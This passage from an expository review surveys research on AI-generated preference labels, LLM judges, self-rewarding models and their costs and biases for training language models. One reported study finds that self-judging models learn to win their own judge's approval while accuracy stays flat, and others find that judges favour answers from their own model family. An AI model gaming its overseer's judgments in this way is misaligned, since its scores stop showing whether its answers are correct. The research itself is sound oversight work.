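The estimate leaves out the cost of training human labellers, the higher pay of experts, and the work of setting up the AI judge. Training can be expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI obtained its summary labels. Labellers went through paid training, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's labelling tasks came from a shared pool, so that researchers could compare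 people's answers.

To choose a prompt for the AI judge, the Google team tried 11 versions for summaries alone and compared the results with several thousand human labels. The price per AI label excludes the cost of those human labels. The calculation also seems to include only one reading of the prompt in each order, although the judge has to read it again after writing its explanation. If a service charged for both readings, an AI label would cost about $0.11 and a human label six times as much.

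AI labels have since become much cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example costs $1.30, based on what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers, and that a wholly AI-made example costs about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. The AI price covers writing the conversation and both answers, and taking a majority vote over 32 judgments from Qwen-3-32B, an open model. Judging accounts for nearly all of that price, at about 0.03 cents per judgment for helpfulness.

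For $1,000, a developer can get 769 human examples for helpfulness or about 98,000 AI-made ones. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models on each kind, and the AI-made examples did as well or better at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Human examples overtook AI-made ones on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and they never did on summaries.

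This experiment compares whole sets of examples, so it cannot isolate the quality of the labels. The win rates also come from a language model's judgments, and its preferences may partly match those of the model that made the labels. When two authors checked 50 of these judgments on each task, they agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

Expert labels are harder to price, partly because companies publish little about how they collect human preference data. The closest available figure is Lambert's upper one, more than $10 a prompt. A one-cent AI label would be a thousand times cheaper, but a developer would first need to know that the AI could judge answers in the expert's subject accurately.

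Lee and colleagues mention speed as an advantage of AI labels but do not measure it. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for human labels, worth about $500,000, as running for six weeks with a delivery each week. The early deliveries help buyer and supplier agree on what is wanted, and the buyer often discards much of that data. Buyers have to book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Delay matters because preference labels are most useful when they compare answers from a recent version of the model in training, and that model may have changed by the sixth week.

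### How consistent the labels were

An AI judge can be set to always choose its most likely response, so that the same prompt produces the same label every time. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the label would stay the same after an irrelevant change to the prompt, and whether it matches the label a person would give.

The order of two summaries is irrelevant to their quality, but it affected which one the models preferred. When the researchers swapped the order, PaLM 2 Large favoured the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18 per cent of pairs. PaLM 2 Small did this in 21 per cent of pairs and Extra Small in 56 per cent. In these pairs, Large nearly always favoured the first summary, while Small and Extra Small usually favoured the second.

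Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of the summaries cancels its position bias but does not make its judgment sound. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever summary comes first. Summary A gets 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, for an average of 0.5. That label trains the reward model to score the two summaries equally, even if one is clearly better.

The prompt also affected how often the judge agreed with the human labels. On summaries, agreement was 76.1 per cent with a short prompt and 78.0 per cent with the best one, but only 69.8 per cent when the prompt included eight worked examples. The best prompts reached 69.1 per cent for helpfulness and 72.1 per cent for harmlessness.

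Lee and colleagues compared the AI judge's 78 per cent agreement with human labels to an estimate that people agreed with each other 73 to 77 per cent of the time on OpenAI's summaries. The two figures come from different kinds of pairs, so their closeness does not show that the judge is as good as a person. Lee and colleagues used only pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, meaning a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues, who measured the human agreement, included pairs at any level of confidence and left out only those that somebody had marked as a tie. They found that labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77 per cent of the time and that the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

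People would probably agree more often on the pairs that Google kept. OpenAI set its cut-off for high-confidence labels where it expected labellers to agree with researchers 80 per cent of the time, and agreement rose to about 85 per cent for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons. The AI judge may therefore have been slightly worse than a trained person on the pairs Google kept, though nobody measured human agreement on the same set.

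Google's team had the judge write 16 different explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting labels. This lowered agreement with people from 78.0 per cent to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent, with the largest drop when the explanations varied most. Using 4 explanations instead of 16 made almost no difference. By contrast, in OpenAI's data, taking the majority label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

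This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy and AI labels biased. Lee and colleagues suspect that the explanations were also worse, because getting varied ones meant sampling less likely words from the judge. Averaging had helped slightly in the Constitutional AI tests, so its effect may depend on the judge and the task.

Banerjee and colleagues distinguish a judge's stability from its agreement with people. In their data, each pair received 32 judgments. On average, 92 per cent of these matched the majority for helpfulness pairs and 88 per cent for summary pairs. They warn that a judge can be this stable without reflecting what people prefer. AI labels can therefore be more repeatable than human labels but no closer to what a careful person would choose.

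### Less accurate reward models, equally good answers

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On human-labelled pairs kept out of training, they picked the preferred summary 74.2 per cent of the time, against 79.3 per cent for the models trained on human labels. The figures were 67.8 against 76.0 per cent for helpfulness and 69.7 against 72.1 per cent for harmlessness. Yet the language models trained with the less accurate reward models did as well as the others on summarisation and helpfulness, and better on harmlessness.

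This is partly because the test favoured human labels. The held-out pairs came from the same data as the human training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning those labellers' habits, which Google's final raters may not have shared.

Another part of the explanation may be that some wrong labels do little damage. Suppose 80 per cent of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and a judge reverses the correct label at random one time in five. The chance that a label favours A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Most labels still favour A, though by a smaller margin, and a reward model that sees many similar pairs can still learn which kind of answer people like. This would not work if the judge always made the same mistake about the same kind of answer.

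The held-out test also measures something different from what matters in training. It counts how often the reward model picks the winner in old pairs, including many close ones. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers, and those scores may only need to push the language model in roughly the right direction.

A small experiment by the Google team supports this point. They labelled summaries with AI twice, once using a short prompt and once using a detailed prompt with explanations. The reward model trained on the short-prompt labels was more accurate, at 77.9 per cent against 74.2. But raters preferred summaries from the model trained using the detailed-prompt labels 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues conclude that people need to rate the finished model's answers, because the reward model's accuracy can be misleading.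 They caution that two models are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Judges no bigger than the model they train

In the main experiment, the judge was much larger than the model it helped to train, so the smaller model may have improved only by learning from a more capable one. The researchers therefore repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge.

Its labels agreed with people's only 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Even so, raters preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68 per cent of the time, which was not significantly below the 71 per cent achieved with the large judge. After correction for length, both figures were 59 per cent.

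This result suggests that AI labels can be produced cheaply, because a small judge costs little to run. It also casts doubt on how well the summary test detects differences in label quality. If labels that agree with people 63 per cent of the time lead to models as popular as those trained on labels that agree 78 per cent of the time, raters may mostly have been rewarding something easy to learn, such as including more of the post. The weaker judge might have done much worse on a task where quality depended on subtle points.

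The team also tried removing the reward model. In this method, direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 while the language model is training. The researchers average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns it. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the average is 7.5. They then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1.

An ordinary reward model is trained on answers written before reinforcement learning began. As the language model changes, its answers become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable. A general-purpose judge does not depend on those answers, but it has to run throughout training, whereas in the usual method it labels each pair once.

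With Extra Small as the judge, raters preferred the directly scored model's summaries to the baseline's 74 per cent of the time. They preferred them to those of the model trained through a reward model with the same judge 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after correcting for length. Raters also preferred the directly scored model to the baseline on helpfulness, 66 per cent of the time. In the helpfulness test, the judge was the same version of Extra Small as the model at the start of training, so no stronger model was involved.

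A model can therefore improve by training on its own ratings, probably because it recognises a helpful answer more reliably than it writes one. This matters to the oversight claim because no stronger model would exist to judge the most capable one. But people could still tell which of these answers were helpful, so the experiment did not test that claim.

### Sharing the work between people and models

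If human and AI labels contain different errors, using both might give better results than either alone. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by training one reward model on OpenAI's human labels and a new set of AI labels. The resulting model beat the baseline 71 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for human labels alone, and raters had no significant preference between the two. Lee and colleagues suggest that using far more AI labels than human ones might work better, as might training on AI labels first and collecting human labels afterwards.

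Banerjee and colleagues had no more success when they mixed human and AI-made examples, spending 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on the human ones and the rest on the AI-made ones. With the mixtures, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries beat reference summaries in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, against 59 per cent with human examples alone and 72 per cent with AI-made examples alone.

Neither team chose which pairs should go to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to send people only the pairs that the AI judge was likely to get wrong. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then checked each label by subtracting the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the answer GPT-4o had chosen.

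A large positive difference means the label fits the general pattern the reward model has learned. A difference near zero, or a negative one, means the pair is hard or GPT-4o may have labelled it wrongly. People relabel pairs from this group, but when the difference is strongly negative, the method reverses the label automatically. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeat the process several times.

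This raised accuracy at predicting human choices from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent on Anthropic's data, with people labelling only 6 per cent of the pairs. Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent on OpenAI's summaries, where people labelled 7 per cent. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Repeating the process with no human labels hardly helped, so the improvement depended on people supplying information the judge lacked. These accuracies are well above those of Google's reward models on data from the same sources, which suggests the two teams' tests were not equally hard.

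If a human label costs a dollar and an AI label a cent, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $7,000, including the human work, compared with $100,000 for human labels alone. Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the corrected labels. These did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels, winning 58.1 per cent of comparisons with a baseline on Anthropic's data, against 55.7 per cent, and 62.3 per cent on summaries, against 60.2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the winners, so this is weaker evidence than Google's human ratings.

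*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models built with a similar method. People label a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models use those labels as a guide for labelling many more. The developers then find new pairs to label that resemble the ones their reward model gets wrong or ranks with low confidence. In a later stage, reward models select further data without human help.

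All these methods look for labels that a model rates as doubtful. They are less suited to finding a mistake that the judge makes confidently and every time, because the reward model will learn the mistake and score the wrong answer highly. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by asking people to check fewer than one pair in a thousand, drawn from the labels that look most secure. This would reveal a judge that had badly misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a consistent error about one uncommon kind of question.

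### People had the last word

In Google's study, people provided the labels that the AI labels were compared with, and people also rated the finished models. This was a sensible way to test whether AI labels could replace human ones on these tasks. But like the Constitutional AI test, it could not show whether the AI judge had noticed errors that people miss. This limit applies even to the harmlessness result, because people decided which answers were harmless.

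Some statistical work on AI labels has the same limit. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines a judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from the human probability. This definition is reasonable when developers want cheap copies of human judgments. But on a question that people usually get wrong, a judge that preferred the right answer would count as biased.

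Lee and colleagues warn that an AI judge's biases can pass into its labels and grow stronger in the trained model. They urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they say the gold standard should be human experts trained to assign preferences carefully under strict policies. Expert labels are likely to be the most expensive, so developers will have a strong financial reason to try AI labels in those fields anyway.

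## Open models trained on GPT-4's preferences

Google could use its own large model as a judge and pay people to rate the results. Few of the groups building open models, which anyone can download and run, could do either. In 2023 some open-model groups began paying for access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and using its ratings as preference labels. Their models did well on chat tests. But in early 2024 researchers found that a model trained to copy GPT-4's answers could do just as well, which suggests that much of the improvement came from learning from a stronger model.

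### A quarter of a million scored answers

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a large set of AI labels for other developers to use. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public collections, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4. They then gave GPT-4 the four answers together, and it scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each answer.

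The 255,864 answers yielded 340,025 labelled pairs. The largest human-labelled set in the paper's comparison, Anthropic's helpfulness data, had 118,263. People wrote the guide to what each score meant, and GPT-4 used it to judge the answers.

Cui and colleagues call AI feedback scalable because it costs less to collect and gets better as the rating model improves. They hope it will become a "scalable and reliable source for future AI oversight". However, their experiments mostly used ordinary chat questions.

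They trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores and several human-labelled sets, then used it for reinforcement learning on an open model, UltraLM-13B. On three sets of questions, UltraLM-13B's average win rate against GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model rose from 52.9 to 69.7 per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

### A chat model with no human raters

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used the UltraFeedback labels to train a small chat model without collecting any human ratings. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it on GPT-4's preferences, pairing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random.

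For this last step they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it:

score = β log( π(answer) / π_start(answer) )

Here π(answer) is the probability the model now gives the answer, π_start(answer) is the probability it gave before this step, and β is a constant, set at 0.1 for Zephyr. The loss formula is the same as for a reward model, but uses these scores instead. At the start both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer 20 times more likely and the rejected one 20 times less likely, the scores become 0.3 and −0.3, and the loss falls to 0.44.

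Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a Meta model ten times its size that was trained on more than a million human annotations, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6 per cent of the time and Llama 2 Chat 70B won 92.7 per cent.

A smaller experiment in the paper separates the effect of GPT-4's labels from that of imitation. After imitation alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and won 85.7 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons. One round of preference training raised these to 7.00 and 86.1 per cent, though the AlpacaEval gain is well within the margin of error. Imitating the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers instead of training on preferences lowered both scores. Preference training therefore seems to work better than imitation, but the imitated answers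 came from 17 models of very uneven ability.

Tunstall and colleagues chose an arithmetic problem to illustrate the improvement. A company invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The model gave a total of $16,000 before preference training and the correct $12,000 after. Asked about a third year at half the previous year's amount, the trained model correctly answered $2,000 but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

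### GPT-4 as teacher, critic and evaluator

Zephyr's builders first trained it to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4. This was common practice, and it meant that the second step used a better model than the first. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the improvement from the second step came from the preference labels or from the better model.

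They distinguished three jobs a strong model can do. A teacher writes answers for the learner to imitate, a critic chooses between two answers during training, and an evaluator chooses between answers in the final test.

The prompts were about 46,000 single questions from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. To test AI feedback, the researchers first trained the learner to imitate the teacher's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts. For each of the other 90 per cent, the critic compared one answer from the teacher with one from the learner, and the learner trained on the results with DPO. To test imitation alone, the researchers trained the learner to imitate the teacher's answers to all the prompts. Using only 10 per cent for imitation was a small handicap, because in a trial with Llama 7B, imitating all the answers worked only slightly better than imitating a tenth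 of them.

In the final test, the evaluator compared answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with answers from the same older OpenAI model. The researchers used one model as both critic and evaluator, with the same prompt wording for both.

| Teacher | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | The usual starting point |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Often more than 10 points better, but much less for Llama 7B |
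| GPT-4 | None | As good as GPT-3.5's answers plus GPT-4's preferences, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than imitating GPT-4 alone |

The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. In the later conference version, Sharma and colleagues also tried the older procedure, which uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, on Mistral 7B. It added at most 3.4 points to the win rate, compared with 14.4 for DPO, although they suspect that limited computing resources reduced the gain.

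The result also complicates the argument about cost. Preference labels suit people because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. But a language model has to read the prompt and both answers before it can compare them, so having it compare two answers may cost more than having it write one.

### Why copying worked as well

Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simplified problem, in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers ranked from worst to best. The learner's choices start at around the 40th percentile and the teacher's at around the 80th. A learner that imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices ends up choosing better answers on average than one that trains on 500,000 pairs of its own choices, even though the true ranking determines every label in those pairs.

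Accurate labels have a limited effect here because preference training only changes how often the learner gives answers it could already give:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", r is the learned score and β is again 0.1. If one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A learner that started out giving the better answer a million times less often than the worse one will still give it nearly 7,000 times less often. The learner's own pairs also contain few excellent answers, so the reward model has little chance to learn how good such answers are.

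This explanation only partly fits the main experiment, because one answer in each pair came from the teacher. GPT-4's preferences added almost nothing even when GPT-4 was the teacher. It probably chose its own answer nearly every time. The labels would then have trained the learner to write more like GPT-4, which it was already learning from imitation.

The ability of the model being trained also mattered. Llama 7B won 45.0 per cent of its comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and only 47.6 per cent after training with Mistral 7B's answers instead. Mistral 7B won 71.1 per cent with its own answers and 68.5 per cent with Llama 7B's.

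AI feedback therefore helped when the learner was strong enough to benefit and the critic was better than the teacher. Sharma and colleagues think it could also beat imitation if the pairs contained answers better than the teacher's and the critic labelled them well. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compared ways of choosing which answers to pair, supports the point about pairs. Training on UltraFeedback's original pairs raised one model's average benchmark score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best method raised it by 0.137.

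### Learning from a stronger model

Tunstall and colleagues describe their method as distillation, meaning that one model learns to reproduce another's answers or judgments. GPT-4 was supervising Zephyr, a far less capable model. Zephyr's scores are therefore no evidence about the oversight claim, which concerns supervisors that may know less than the models they supervise.

These models are better evidence for the label-volume claim, because a small team came close to Llama 2 Chat's results without paying for a million human annotations. But only developers who are behind can save money this way, since the developer of the most capable model has no better model to copy.

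Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to human labels. People writing thousands of answers may be hurried or poorly informed, yet still recognise a good answer. Human comparisons can therefore make a model's answers better than the ones people would have written for it.

### The same model set the labels and the scores

GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and chose the winners in the tests, so it could favour a model for habits it learned from those labels. Tunstall and colleagues call this their main limitation, because GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and wordy answers that may be wrong.

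*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured a related bias in newer judges by comparing them with human labels and six unrelated judges. In most pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model's answers more than the comparison would predict. A model trained on a judge's labels may resemble the judge less than a model from the same family does, so the effect on Zephyr's scores could be smaller.

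In Sharma's experiment, GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator. This should have helped the models trained on its preferences, which makes their failure to beat the models trained to imitate its answers more striking. But GPT-4 may also rate answers higher when they sound like its own, which would help the imitators. The experiment had no human ratings, which could have settled this.

Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's. On 266 pairs, the majority vote of three students gave the researchers' models an average win rate of 64.3 per cent, close to GPT-4's 67.3, but the two differed widely on some sets of questions. On one set, GPT-4 put the win rate at 61.0 per cent and the students at 46.3, and on another, GPT-4 put it at 57.1 and the students at 68.1. For the reasoning questions, an expert worked out the correct answers, and the resulting score closely matched the students'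 votes, while GPT-4 had underrated the model. The gain was probably real, but GPT-4's judgments did not reliably show which kinds of question it came from.

### Labels from a much weaker model

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found that a weak rater did not do much worse than a strong one, which suggests that the improvement does not depend on a strong rater. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on some of Anthropic's human preference labels, then used it to label the remaining pairs. It agreed with the human labels on 60.6 per cent of those pairs.

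Models 10 to 100 times larger than OPT-125M did at least as well when trained on its labels as when trained on human labels. A large reward model, standing in for human raters, scored the answers. GPT-4 also compared the two sets of answers on 100 prompts and preferred each set about equally often. Results on summarization were similar. Replacing OPT-125M with a stronger labeller, including GPT-4, made little difference to a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

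Some of the human labels were doubtful. For example, when someone asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the small model chose an answer that suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human rater chose one that only asked whether the person meant nutrients. When the small model and the human raters disagreed, the large reward model agreed with the small model 44.3 per cent of the time.

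Another result suggests that the test was not very sensitive to the labels. Tao and Li trained a learner only on pairs where the small model had contradicted the human rater. It still improved more than two-thirds as much as it did with all the pairs. The learner had first imitated the chosen answers, and copying almost any reasonable reply may help a model that has only learned to continue text.

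*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers another reason why weak data can work. Preference training uses the difference between two answers, so a learner can improve even when the preferred answer is weak. Neither finding requires a strong rater, which suggests that distillation is not the complete explanation. But Tao and Li's labeller learned its standard from people, on tasks that people can judge. Dialogue also has no answer key that would expose a shared mistake.

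### A model that rates its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate rater. They argue that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback, and that a model that gets better at judging as it trains might eventually provide it.

The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, filtered to agree with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of 5, averaging three attempts. The best and worst answers formed a pair for DPO. They did this twice, using the improved model as the judge the second time.

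| | After human data | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length (first model = 100) | 100 | 142 | 234 |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

Distillation from a stronger rater cannot explain these gains, just as it could not explain the improvement in Google's small model when it trained on its own ratings. The researchers did have some outside help, since they used Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop each round of training.

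GPT-4 supplied most of the test scores, and the answers more than doubled in length. Judges often favour longer answers. The authors also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found the same trend. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model while controlling for length. The win rate still rose over four rounds, from 26.9 to 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5 per cent, but only slightly in the last.

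### Where self-rating fails

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. They found little improvement in mathematics and reasoning, and suspected the cause was too few such questions in their starting data. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers.

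*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) derives a limit on when one round of self-rating can reliably improve a model. The limit depends on the average of 1/p over all prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer to a prompt. This average is higher when the model is less sure of its answers. It is 2 if p is always one half, and 1,000 if p is always one in a thousand. Once the average is about as large as the number of samples used in a round, no method can make a single round of self-rating reliably improve the model.

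Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school maths problems, judge their own answers and train on the verdicts. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct, according to an answer key the models never saw, stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

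Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the models from writing out their reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is right 84 per cent of the time can be overrated by at most 16 percentage points. With written reasoning, the measured gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55 per cent of wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to check cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent, but this method depends on a judge that can answer the question itself.

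## AI judges on questions they cannot answer

Making a judge commit to its own answer first, as Zhou did, does not help when that answer is wrong, which is likely to happen more often on harder tasks. Researchers have tested judges on questions the judges cannot answer by using experts or answer keys to determine the correct answers.

### Finance questions with and without an answer key

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and each pair took about an hour to write and check. In one question, a trader leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of March in both 2024 and 2025. The trader must record the lease in the 2023 accounts. The accounting rule spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine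 months to December is $7,875, of which $4,875 is still owed. A judge that did not know this rule might well accept an expense of $3,000, because that is what the trader had paid.

The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, one of the tests on which Zephyr had done well. MT-Bench supplies reference answers written by GPT-4 for these questions, but 15 of the 40 answers were wrong or used invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them.

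Six models answered all 200 questions, and the researchers collected three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also marked the answers to them. They had the reference answers and counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14 per cent of answers on which the markers reached no consensus or were unsure.

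Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. It did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

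A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a judge and an expert agree on 90 pairs out of 100 and chance alone would give 50, kappa is 0.8. The table separates the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
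|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Phi-4's judgments were no better than chance on questions it could not answer. GPT-4o did somewhat better than chance, but using its own wrong answer as the reference lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. The pattern was similar when judges marked one answer at a time, with GPT-4o's kappa at 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. The human reference raised its kappa on the questions it could not answer to 0.81.

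The main problem seems to be that the judge lacked the correct answer, because the human reference closed most of the gap. The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder in general, which could by itself make the answers harder to judge. The reference also changes the task, since a person has already solved the problem and the judge only needs to compare two texts.

A reference answer has to be correct to help the judges, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had marked correct, and 0.69 with a human-written answer. Kappa fell to 0.21 when people deliberately altered the reference to make it wrong. Checking a model's answer should take an expert less time than writing one, so using model-written references could be cheaper. However, Krumdick and colleagues warn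 that judges favour their own answers more when they use them as references.

All five judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer many more such questions and would presumably judge them better. They would likely show the same weakness on harder questions, where fewer people could supply a reference answer.

### Tests with harder pairs

Expert marking is slow, so Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from questions that already had answer keys. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, style would do little to help a judge pick the right one.

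The test has 350 pairs, of which 154 concern college-level knowledge, 98 reasoning puzzles, 56 competition maths and 42 programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as a mistake. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25 per cent, while one that guessed once per pair and made the same choice in both orders would score 50 per cent.

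GPT-4o scored 51 per cent with a simple prompt and 57 per cent when told to write its own answer first. It was at a disadvantage because the pairs came from questions that were difficult for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64 per cent on the same pairs, but only 45 per cent on another set made from its own answers.

The best score Tan and colleagues report is 81 per cent, for o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in early 2025. It judged all 42 programming pairs correctly and 90 per cent of the reasoning pairs, but only 68 per cent of the knowledge pairs. Longer reasoning may help a judge more with finding a bug than with checking a fact it never learned. Models have improved greatly since then, so the best judges would probably score well above 81 per cent now.

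*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a later test of three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model, scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. When another language model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks. Legal drafting leaves more room for opinion than an accounting sum does, so some of the difference may not be error.

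### Why more labels do not help

AI labels are cheap, so a developer who knows that they contain mistakes may want to make up for this by collecting more. Suppose the labels are numerical ratings of an answer's quality, and the developer averages n of them. Each rating equals the true quality plus a systematic error b, which is the same every time, plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the random errors are independent and average zero, then:

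expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Averaging shrinks only the second term, so more labels bring the total closer to b² but never below it.

Suppose human labels have no systematic error and a standard deviation of 1, while AI labels have a systematic error of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten AI labels cost as much as one human label. The average of n human labels has an expected squared error of 1/n. For the same money, the average of 10n AI labels has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.25/(10n).

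| Human labels | AI labels for the same price | Error with human labels | Error with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| 11 | 110 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

AI labels are far better on a very small budget, but human labels are better on a budget of 11 or more. Even if AI labels were free and unlimited, human labels would still be better from 12 upwards, because 1/12 is less than 0.09.

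Training can make a systematic error more harmful than the formula implies. Liu and colleagues point out that it steers the language model towards the answers the reward model overrates most.

Human labels contain systematic errors, which the example leaves out. Besides a preference for long answers, Lambert lists raters' susceptibility to flattery and their tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This does not establish which verdicts were right, but it suggests that hiring more raters of the same kind would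 not have settled that question.

If the human labels in the example had a systematic error of 0.2, they would be the better choice only with 20 or more labels. With an error of 0.3 or more, AI labels would be better at every budget. An AI judge may also have learned its errors from people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases, and warns that human labels may no longer be reliable ground truth.

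### How many expert labels a judge can save
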